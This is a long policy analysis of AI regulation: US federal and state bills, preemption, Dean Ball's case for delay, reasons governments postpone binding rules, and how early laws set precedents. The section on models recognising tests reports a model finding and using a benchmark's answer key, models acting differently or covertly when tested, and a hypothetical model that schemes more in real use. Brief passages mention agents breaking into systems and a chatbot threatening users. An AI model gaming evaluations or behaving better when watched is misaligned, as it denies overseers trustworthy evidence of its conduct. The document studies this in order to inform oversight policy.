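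In November Trahan began rewriting the bill, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to Politico, cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement.

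The change to preemption matters most for states that go beyond California. New York requires an incident report within 72 hours. The June draft would probably have replaced that with the federal limit of 15 days. Trahan's version would let New York keep its own limit, but companies would then still have to follow different rules in different states, which preemption is meant to prevent.

### Anthropic's bill and the power to stop a model

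The federal rules described in the June draft would give the government reports, audits and penalties, but no specific power to halt a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model.

Both drafts use the same threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The June draft uses it to determine which dangers a company has to plan for, while under Anthropic's bill it is what the government has to prove in court.

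The Fable case would probably have gone differently under such a law. The department would have had to persuade a judge that a jailbreak that exposed some flaws in code created a near-term risk on that scale. That looks difficult on the published facts, though officials may have known more. Anthropic would benefit from this burden of proof, since the export controls had stopped its product. A judge would also have to give reasons, which the Commerce Department can avoid when it negotiates a model's return in private. The drawback is that if officials were right about a model, attackers could keep using it while the court heard the case, unless the judge could order a temporary halt.

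### The September accord and the new Congress

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump issued an executive order alongside the accord and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord includes outside audits, as the FRONTIER Act does, but no authority can penalise a company that drops its auditor or ignores the findings.

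The November elections then changed the makeup of Congress, with Democrats winning at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen members.

The FRONTIER Act lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, unless both chambers pass it first. Trahan has a reason to wait a few weeks, because she can then reintroduce her own version in a House that her party controls.

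Getting a bill past the Senate and the president would be harder. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which means at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Some Republicans want a law. After the June order, Senator Ted Cruz said it was now Congress's turn and that lawmakers had to address catastrophic risk. But he also wants to avoid losing ground to China, and he may not accept a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place.

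Democrats haven't agreed on a procedure either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions.

### Dean Ball's argument that there was time

Ball made his case for delay in the summer of 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a post in his newsletter, he argued that legislators should wait until someone had demonstrated the potential for catastrophe more clearly. They could then write a law based on evidence and aimed at the likeliest dangers. He also expected such evidence to push the federal government to act, and thought it better suited to the task than a state. (He had a separate objection about the precedent the bill would set.)

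Supporters of the bill replied that by then it would be too late. Ball answered that they had to believe three things at once:

- Models would leap from being almost harmless to being able to cause catastrophes of the kind SB 1047 described, such as $500 million in damage.
- Those models would be uncontrolled, because their developers published the weights or guarded them badly, because open developers quickly copied them, or because a malicious group trained its own.
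- Policymakers would stay indifferent while this happened, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the first belief fairly believable and the combination of all three very unlikely. Requiring all three lowers the odds by less than it seems, because they are connected. A sudden leap would leave developers less time to build safeguards and legislators less time to notice. As an invented example, if each belief has a probability of 0.3 and they are independent, all three hold with a probability of 0.027. If a leap raises the chance of poor control to 0.6, and the two together raise the chance of government inaction to 0.6, the probability is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108, four times as high. Ball's argument therefore depends on the second and third beliefs staying unlikely even after the first has come true.

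#### A leap in capability

Ball wrote that the models available in 2024 weren't dangerous, and most supporters of SB 1047 agreed. Less than two years later, Mythos was finding thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. That was fast, but there were warnings, such as Anthropic's extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI's high cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026.

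Ball asked whether progress would be sudden, and the leap he described didn't quite happen. How fast progress is compared with lawmaking matters more. Mythos appeared eleven months after Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. California passed SB 53 within that time, but the EU had needed more than three years for its AI Act.

Anthropic's preview of Mythos also showed what the model could do, but not how much damage attackers would have done with it, partly because the company restricted access.

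#### Control of the dangerous models

Ball was mostly right about deliberate releases. The first model with these abilities came from a company that kept the weights private and chose its first users carefully. He had also expected companies to let the government test new models before release, and the leading ones did.

Ball was less right about how well developers would control their models. In 2024 he was thinking of customers with bad intentions, whom a company could detect by monitoring how they used its service. In the year's incidents with AI agents, the agents got into other organisations' systems during developers' tests, so there was no customer to detect. Poor control by the developer was one of Ball's four routes to an uncontrolled model, and it has happened, though he had pictured it as a failure to stop misuse.

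Evidence on open models is still emerging. Ball trusted Meta and Mistral not to release models recklessly, because their investors and employees would object. He didn't discuss Chinese open developers at that point in his argument. The Decoder describes their models as much cheaper than the American ones and not far behind them. If a Chinese developer publishes an open model as capable as Mythos, the White House framework won't apply to it. Nobody has publicly reported a malicious group training such a model itself.

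#### Governments' response

Ball's most accurate prediction was about governments. He wrote that the federal government "tends to lash out aggressively" when it feels threatened, and that it already had tools to restrict AI. The White House issued its order about two months after the Mythos preview and ended public access to Fable ten days later. Ball had also named Scott Wiener as someone who would get a state law passed if the evidence appeared, and Wiener went on to get one passed.

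The federal government is alarmed but has not yet produced the law that Ball was waiting for. He had promised a rule grounded in evidence and more precisely tailored than SB 1047. SB 1047 was public, named the harms it covered and let developers argue their case in court. The federal review has a secret threshold, undefined terms and no deadline for several decisions. Congress has had the evidence from Mythos for about eight months and has not passed anything. Ball's 18-month window runs until October 2027, so Congress could still prove him right. However, his argument left out the time that a law passed at the end of that window would need to take effect.

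His narrower claim has held up so far, since rejecting SB 1047 did leave policymakers time to act before any catastrophe of the kind the bill described. But they have not used that time well, and Ball has become one of the sharpest critics of how Washington has used it.

#### Ball's later view

Ball supported some legislation before Mythos. In April 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers who chose to take part, and that those developers get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Ball also drafted a federal bill that year, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which combined transparency rules for frontier models with a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The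 Obernolte–Trahan draft has the same basic structure. So Ball thought a federal disclosure law was worth having within about a year of calling SB 1047 premature, and before the evidence that led the White House to change its position.

Ball still opposed compulsory approval. The James Madison Institute reports that in May 2026 he and Kevin Frazier suggested companies could agree to share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, without any new law. When Trump's order created something similar, Ball called it a small-to-medium mistake. He couldn't see what intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer, and he expected the order to become the basis of a licensing system. He also agreed publicly with Trahan that Congress had to act, because frontier model development crosses state lines and merits a federal law that overrides state laws.

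After the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, he wrote that his prediction had come true. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that nobody, including the officials granting licences, knew what a company had to do to get one. The version in his Hyperdimensional newsletter carries a note that it isn't an official or unofficial view of OpenAI.

Ball still holds the principle behind his 2024 post. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". But a reactive government still has to prepare. If Congress had passed the transparency bill Ball drafted in 2025, officials facing Mythos a year later would have had a public law to start from.

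## Why governments put off binding rules

Dean Ball wanted Congress to wait until someone had demonstrated the danger more clearly. Others have asked governments to wait because the tests are unreliable, because the technology keeps changing, or because another country might pull ahead. These arguments support delaying different rules. For example, the unreliability of tests is a good reason not to make a model's release depend on its score, but it hardly justifies letting companies keep their results secret.

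### Unreliable tests

If a law allows a company to release a model only after the model passes a test, a bad test will hold back some safe models and let through some dangerous ones.

Researchers have found many flaws in published benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Just over half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

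*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in roughly the same order, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often didn't. The rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test companies report for a new commercial model.

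These findings are only indirect evidence about the tests that frontier laws need. Bean and colleagues reviewed papers published up to 2024, and Desai and colleagues left out tasks with more than one exchange, such as tests of whether an agent can break into a network.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a benchmark can't show how much better the next model is once the best ones get nearly everything right. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), calls such a benchmark "saturated". AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every five months. At that rate, if the longest task in a test takes a skilled person eight hours and the best model can manage one hour, models would reach the test's limit in 15 months, which is less time than the EU needed to make its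 AI Act enforceable against model developers.

#### Models that recognise a test

Many models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts from a collection of 746 came from tests or real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest. Because the models were asked to make this judgment, the scores don't measure how often they consider the question unprompted.

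*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in its models' internal activity that they recognized they were being tested. These signs appeared in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

A model can distort a test's result if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that, in one case, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. A model may also behave better in a test than elsewhere. When OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, the model took more covert actions.

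Researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice when a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. But the paper also cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested.

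Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how a model could meet a legal limit on scheming in tests but exceed it in real use. A model that schemes in 5% of test runs would pass a 10% limit. If it holds back in tests, and its rate in real use is 20 percentage points higher, it would actually scheme 25% of the time. Running the same test more often wouldn't reveal the gap.

A bad test result is informative even if the model recognised the test, because a model that breaks into a practice network must be able to do so. Test recognition therefore weakens a law that clears any model with a good score much more than a law that requires extra safeguards after a bad one. A duty to test and report applies whatever the score.

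#### Access for outside testers

Waiting doesn't improve the tests unless somebody can work on them. Outsiders can do some of that work without a law, as the benchmark studies show. But they need a company's cooperation to test a model before release or examine its internals. They would need access to the internals, for example, to adjust a model's internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. Li and colleagues also got their most reliable measurements by using real conversations from the same family of models as the one being tested, and outsiders may not have such conversations for a new model.

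A government that depends on voluntary access can lose it, as AISI did with Mythos 5.1. The poor state of testing is therefore a reason to adopt at least one binding rule early, one that gives testers a right of access. The European Commission has had such a right since August 2026.

### Changing technology

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in *A Moving Target* that legislators keep regulating the technology of the day just before it changes. The essay, written after the US Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, uses the EU as its main example. Soon after negotiators added general-purpose models and a compute threshold to the EU's AI Act, companies began to improve models by letting them reason for longer when answering, and to release them in smaller steps. The EU therefore had to adjust again through its Code of Practice.

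Leicht doesn't think legislators can solve this by watching for early signs. Companies can use the same chips for many methods, so legislators can't tell from spending on chips which method will succeed. Effects on jobs or growth are easier to observe, but a new method could raise capabilities so suddenly that these effects would show up too late. He concludes that nobody knows enough yet to write comprehensive rules.

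Compute thresholds are the clearest example in Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Lawmakers designed them around pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Caputo explains that this worked well while more computation and data reliably produced more capable models. By early 2025, leading companies were reportedly gaining less from larger training runs, perhaps because suitable text was running short. They turned to reasoning models, which use more computation when they answer.

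A training compute threshold doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer questions. Suppose one model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and another took 2 × 10^25. Only the second is above the EU's threshold, even if the first performs better because it spends ten times as long on each answer.

Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that larger training runs were still producing better models, although a growing share of the improvement came from techniques applied after pretraining. Thresholds have therefore become less accurate but still have some use. Leicht thought SB 1047's threshold would already have been unreliable for identifying the leading models, but he didn't mention that a state agency would have updated it every year from 2027.

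The break-ins of July 2026 support Leicht's argument better. The EU and China had largely exempted internal testing from their rules. Waiting for an incident doesn't guarantee that legislators will address the right risk, either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a response to the Hugging Face break-in that two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system. However, it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began in such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered it.

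Leicht still opposed the ban on state laws. He supports reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation because they are useful whatever method companies adopt next. His argument supports postponing detailed technical rules, or letting officials amend them quickly, but not postponing disclosure.

### Thin evidence of harm

In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 partly because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Governor Newsom also asked for an approach based on evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, say that nobody can check estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe against past cases, because no such catastrophe has happened. A government that acts on these estimates accepts real downsides to prevent something that may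 never happen.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Part of the reason is that developers don't share everything they know about their models. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend either course.

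Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to obtain. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to neglect effects that are hard to measure.

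A good safety record can mislead too. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each flight would survive nine flights about 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues argue that whether ignorance about the risks justifies delay depends on the kind of rule. It may be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with a model. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by making them assess and document risks. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and five in part, while the UK had only one, its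 testing institute.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, also expects that governments could greatly help research by getting developers to report more.

Casper and colleagues are too quick to treat the drawbacks of process rules as negligible. As the European Commission found in 2026, a government can set up a reporting system and still have incomplete information.

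They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. A 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that the article didn't list. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong. The article called for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, which need not include disclosure. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, and Fei-Fei Li, one of the five with unlisted ties, later worked on the California report that recommended disclosure and incident reporting. The two sides therefore disagree less about a first rule than the titles of their papers suggest.

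More evidence has since arrived, so it is now possible to check whether a lack of evidence was what held governments back. California adopted a law after a year of study. The UK and the US federal government have not passed one, even though they have seen what Mythos could do and what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Officials could reply that this is still not evidence of mass casualties, but they would then need to say what evidence, short of a catastrophe, would be enough.

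### Competition and trade pressure

A country might accept strict rules if its rivals did too, but not want to slow down alone. Bengio and colleagues expect this reluctance to be strongest when governments think others aren't adopting comparable measures. President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he sees as critical to global competition and the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

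Some rules would slow a country's AI development more than others. A compulsory 30-day review could delay every model by a month, while a company can publish a safety framework without delaying a release. An argument against requiring the review therefore doesn't automatically apply to requiring the framework.

Since 2023, China, the rival American politicians worry about most, has required security checks before AI models are released to the public. The Decoder still describes Chinese open models as not far behind American ones. This is weak evidence that checks are harmless, because China might have advanced faster without them and its checks mostly concern content. But the checks do undermine the claim that American developers face a competitor without binding rules.

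The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, so American developers competing in the EU must also bear the costs of complying. Even so, France, Germany and Italy worried in 2023 about holding back their own developers. The same duty may be harder for a small company to afford than for a large one, which is one reason for the revenue thresholds in American state laws.

A government may also fear trade retaliation, even if a rule does its own industry no harm. British ministers reportedly delayed their bill partly to align with the Trump administration, but AISI still lost access to some American models in September 2026. The EU kept the dates for its rules on AI models despite American hostility to its regulation of technology companies.

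### Which government should act

Companies that operate across the United States can face many different AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

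*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence in public comments on federal AI policy. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice towards a policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the choice. By that definition, CCIA is an issue advocate.

CCIA's figures also cover AI laws of every kind. The two frontier laws from that year, in California and New York, now largely match, so developers of frontier models face far fewer differences between state laws than one might expect from the figure of 131 laws.

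A dispute over which government should act can't justify having no rule. It gives a state a reason to wait only if a federal law is likely to follow soon, and Congress has not passed one. Similarly, Britain's plan to seek an international agreement first justifies waiting only if an agreement is likely soon.

The dispute also makes a federal law harder to pass, because each side wants something in return. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the kill switch bill, would reject a law that stopped states from going further. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may act before Congress does.

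### Too few experts

A regulator without technical staff has to trust what companies tell it or make decisions it can't properly justify. Bengio and colleagues report that some public institutions struggle to build enough expertise to engage with AI research. The EU's AI Office is also short of staff.

Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that governments should have built expert institutions before trying to pass binding rules. He wrote that safety institutes attracted much less opposition than regulation did, and that their advice would carry weight once the risks became more concrete. He acknowledged that this plan is less convincing if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller incidents as a warning.

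Britain has come closest to following this plan, with AISI, and the smaller incidents the plan relied on have happened. So far, the expertise and evidence haven't been enough to produce a bill.

Lawmakers can deal with a staff shortage by adopting a rule and delaying the date its duties start. New York did this while it set up its new office. A legal duty also gives an agency a reason to hire, and a simple disclosure rule needs fewer experts. An official can see that a company hasn't published its safety framework without understanding virology, though judging whether the framework is any good does take that knowledge.

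### Lobbying and the small reward for prevention

Companies notice a law's paperwork straight away and have good reason to organise against it, while voters rarely notice a disaster the law prevented. Leicht argued in 2024 that rules on future dangers therefore bring political trouble first and benefits later. He thought the opponents of SB 1047 had got to know each other during that fight and would mobilise faster next time.

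In his 2025 essay, Leicht wrote that advocates who warn of enormous danger and then propose modest rules give politicians little to campaign on. A law that does nothing until models reach a set capability earns a legislator even less credit. He admitted that some readers disagreed, and that modest rules may attract supporters who would reject anything stronger.

The companies' positions are easier to document than their influence. European companies asked for a pause in the AI Act and later got a narrower delay. The technology industry opposed SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. Neither the EU's lawmakers nor Newsom gave lobbying as a reason. CCIA opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it.

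AI companies don't always oppose rules, as Anthropic's support for SB 53 showed.

The political reward for regulating AI may now be growing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the poll combined the two subjects, so it doesn't measure how many voters care about testing frontier models. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Less than a week after the election, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. The FRONTIER Act has not had a vote in either chamber. This fits Leicht's argument, since voters can see a higher electricity bill more easily than a risk that a law has reduced.

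### Stated reasons and independent evidence

In the table, "said" means that an official gave the reason in public, and "reported" means that journalists or other outsiders attributed it to the government.

| Reason for delay | China: general AI law | EU: high-risk duties | California: 2024 veto | UK: frontier bill | US: federal statute | What independent evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
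| Unreliable tests | – | Said: technical standards were late | – | – | – | Not letting a good score alone clear a model for release |
| Changing technology | Said, by a judge | – | Said | – | – | Postponing detailed rules, or making them easy to amend |
| Thin evidence of harm | – | – | Said | – | – | Caution about strict limits; a weaker reason since 2025 |
| Competition or trade pressure | – | – | – | Reported | Said | Little either way on how much rules slow a country |
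| Which government should act | – | – | – | Said | Said | Coordinating rules, but not having none |
| Too few experts | – | Said: national authorities were late | – | Said | – | Allowing time between adoption and enforcement |
| Lobbying or small political reward | – | Companies publicly asked for a pause | Reported | – | Reported | Companies' positions, but not how far they changed decisions |

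## What early rules hand on to later ones, and what they cost

In a 2024 post in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball also objected that SB 1047 would set a precedent for regulating new technologies because of "almost entirely speculative risks". He expected many promising technologies in the coming decade and thought it unwise to start regulating them this way. This objection doesn't depend on how much time legislators had.

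California's laws can influence legislators in Albany and Washington without binding them, because people usually find it easier to reuse an existing rule than to write a new one.

### How a first rule becomes a precedent

Early rules first influence later ones during drafting. A legislator who needs a definition of a frontier model can write one or borrow one that another legislature has already debated. South Korean officials cited international practice when they chose 10^26 operations as their threshold. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, has proposed that AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, all of which California already requires. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he withdrew the bill this year but plans to reintroduce it.

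Companies build their compliance around an early rule. Once a developer has written a safety framework for California, a law elsewhere adds little work unless its definitions differ. Even a company that opposed the first law therefore has a reason to want the second to match it.

Groups that pushed for the rule remain to defend it. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. When the Obernolte–Trahan draft proposed preempting state laws in June 2026, another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose the change. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

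Finally, once a state law passes, its opponents need a majority of their own, either to repeal it or to get Congress to override it. Before that, they only had to stop the bill in one chamber or persuade the governor to veto it. Both attempts to override state AI laws in 2025 failed, and Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that the second failure could have lasting repercussions for the industry. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption".

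President Biden's 2023 order skipped this last stage because his successor could cancel it on his own. The order lasted fifteen months, but its compute threshold is still in use.

### Three provisions from 2023 to 2026

The table follows three provisions through the American texts.

| Text | Compute threshold | Size of company for the main duties | Harm that defines the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | 10^26, as an interim figure | None | No figure |
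| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | 10^26, and more than $100 million in training cost | None | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Largely as in SB 53 |
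| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same figures as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; extra duties above $5 billion and $10 billion | Same figures as SB 53, with a changed list of dangers |

#### The 10^26 threshold

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report, and set a threshold of 10^26 operations until the department did so. SB 1047 kept the number. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also repeats the order's description of a large computing cluster almost word for word, including the network speed of 100 gigabits per second.

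Legislators didn't copy the order's much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Governor Newsom later objected that SB 1047 ignored small, specialised models that could be just as dangerous. A threshold like this would have partly met his objection.

California legislators made the threshold in SB 53 harder to change than the one in SB 1047, which a state agency would have reset every year from 2027. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators replaced that power with a yearly report to the legislature, one of many changes they made to address opponents' concerns.

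The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it. The official would have to consider more efficient training methods, though these are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a company reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A dangerous ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in three years, a quarter of the 10^26 threshold, and the official could not lower the threshold to cover it.

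For now, the compute threshold works better than it did at first. Ball noted in 2024 that SB 1047 wouldn't have applied to any model then available to the public, but by 2026 the largest American developers were publishing frameworks under SB 53. That law also has a better counting method. Its definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, adds the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work to a later stage of training. The FRONTIER Act copied this method. None of the texts counts the computation a model uses to answer questions, which was one of Caputo's criticisms of compute thresholds.

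#### The $500 million revenue line

SB 53 originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million shortly before the final vote, again to address opposition. New York then adopted the new threshold, and the June draft also uses it. Hendrix reported that the draft's threshold would capture firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The threshold didn't come from SB 1047, where $500 million was an amount of damage.

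The FRONTIER Act dropped the figure less than ten months after Newsom signed it into law. The new test is based mainly on what a company spends on AI. A developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations and spent $2 billion on AI over three years, but earns $30 million a year, would be exempt from most of SB 53's duties because of its low revenue. The FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer. A company that earns $600 million a year but spent $700 million on AI over the same period would be large under California's law but not under the federal bill. Spending is the better measure for finding companies that can build the most dangerous models, since a well-funded laboratory can do so before it has many customers.

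#### Catastrophic risk

SB 1047 didn't specify how many casualties counted as "mass". An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the final law lowered it to 50. The figure then spread quickly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft largely matched the definitions in California and New York. An Illinois bill, though not the one the state adopted, repeats California's definition almost word for word, and Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures.

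The FRONTIER Act keeps the numbers in California's SB 53 but changes which dangers count. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The federal bill adds cyber weapons and covers any assistance that isn't publicly available. It also requires developers to report losing control of a model even if no one is hurt, which SB 53 does not. That requirement would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

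The same definition would also have much heavier consequences under the FRONTIER Act than under SB 53, where it mostly determines what a company has to write about and report. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that a catastrophic risk was present or impending, and violating the order could cost a company $10 million a day. Legislators chose the figure of 50 people for a disclosure law, and it may not be the right one for deciding when to suspend a model.

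### Ball's objection and the precedent of doing nothing

Ball was right that later legislators would copy an early law, but they mostly copied definitions and disclosure duties. None of the three state laws includes SB 1047's bar on dangerous releases, the part of the bill that depended most on judging an uncertain risk. California therefore set a precedent for making companies explain an uncertain risk. Ball himself proposed a federal transparency law in 2025.

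The table can't be used to test his larger worry, that regulating one technology this way would make legislators quicker to regulate others. The gene-splicing rules are some evidence against it. In 1976 American officials put binding conditions on research that nobody had shown to be dangerous, yet nearly fifty years later members of Congress still opposed SB 1047 partly because there was little evidence of harm.

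Leaving a field unregulated can also set a precedent. Companies invest on the assumption that they may release a model whenever they like, and anyone who later proposes a rule has to justify taking that freedom away. Newsom's veto in California seems to have had a somewhat similar effect. New York's legislature had passed its own ban on dangerous releases, but removed it after California settled for disclosure.

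With no federal law in place, officials set a different precedent. They restricted Anthropic's Fable through export controls not designed for the purpose, and OpenAI then limited its next launch at their request. An administration that wants to hold back a model can now cite both cases. Ball, who wanted to avoid a bad precedent, has since sharply criticised this one.

However, this reply could justify a law on every new technology as soon as it appears. It is better to compare how easily legislators could correct each mistake. An expiry date makes a rule easier to correct, because supporters have to win a new vote to keep it. The June draft would have ended both the federal duties and the limits on states after three years. Fiefia objected to even a temporary limit on states, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act's section on state laws has no end date.

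### Colorado's law, replaced before it applied

An early law can also disappear, as Colorado's did. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed an AI Act that covered "consequential decisions", such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than frontier models. It would have required developers of AI systems used for these decisions, and the businesses using them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Many of those businesses would also have had to assess the systems' effects.

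Polis had reservations when he signed the law and asked legislators to improve it before its duties started in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed the start to 30 June 2026 instead. Elon Musk's xAI and the federal Justice Department then challenged the law in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled or the duties had started, Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

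Colorado had given itself the long lead time that can make early adoption worthwhile, and legislators used it to review the law. But the original duties never applied, so the state learned nothing about whether they reduced discrimination or how much they cost in practice. Any company that had prepared on time had paid for some work it no longer needed. In the earlier invented example, a government that repeals a rule before it starts has at least learned that the risk is mild, whereas Colorado's lawmakers had only two years of argument about the law.

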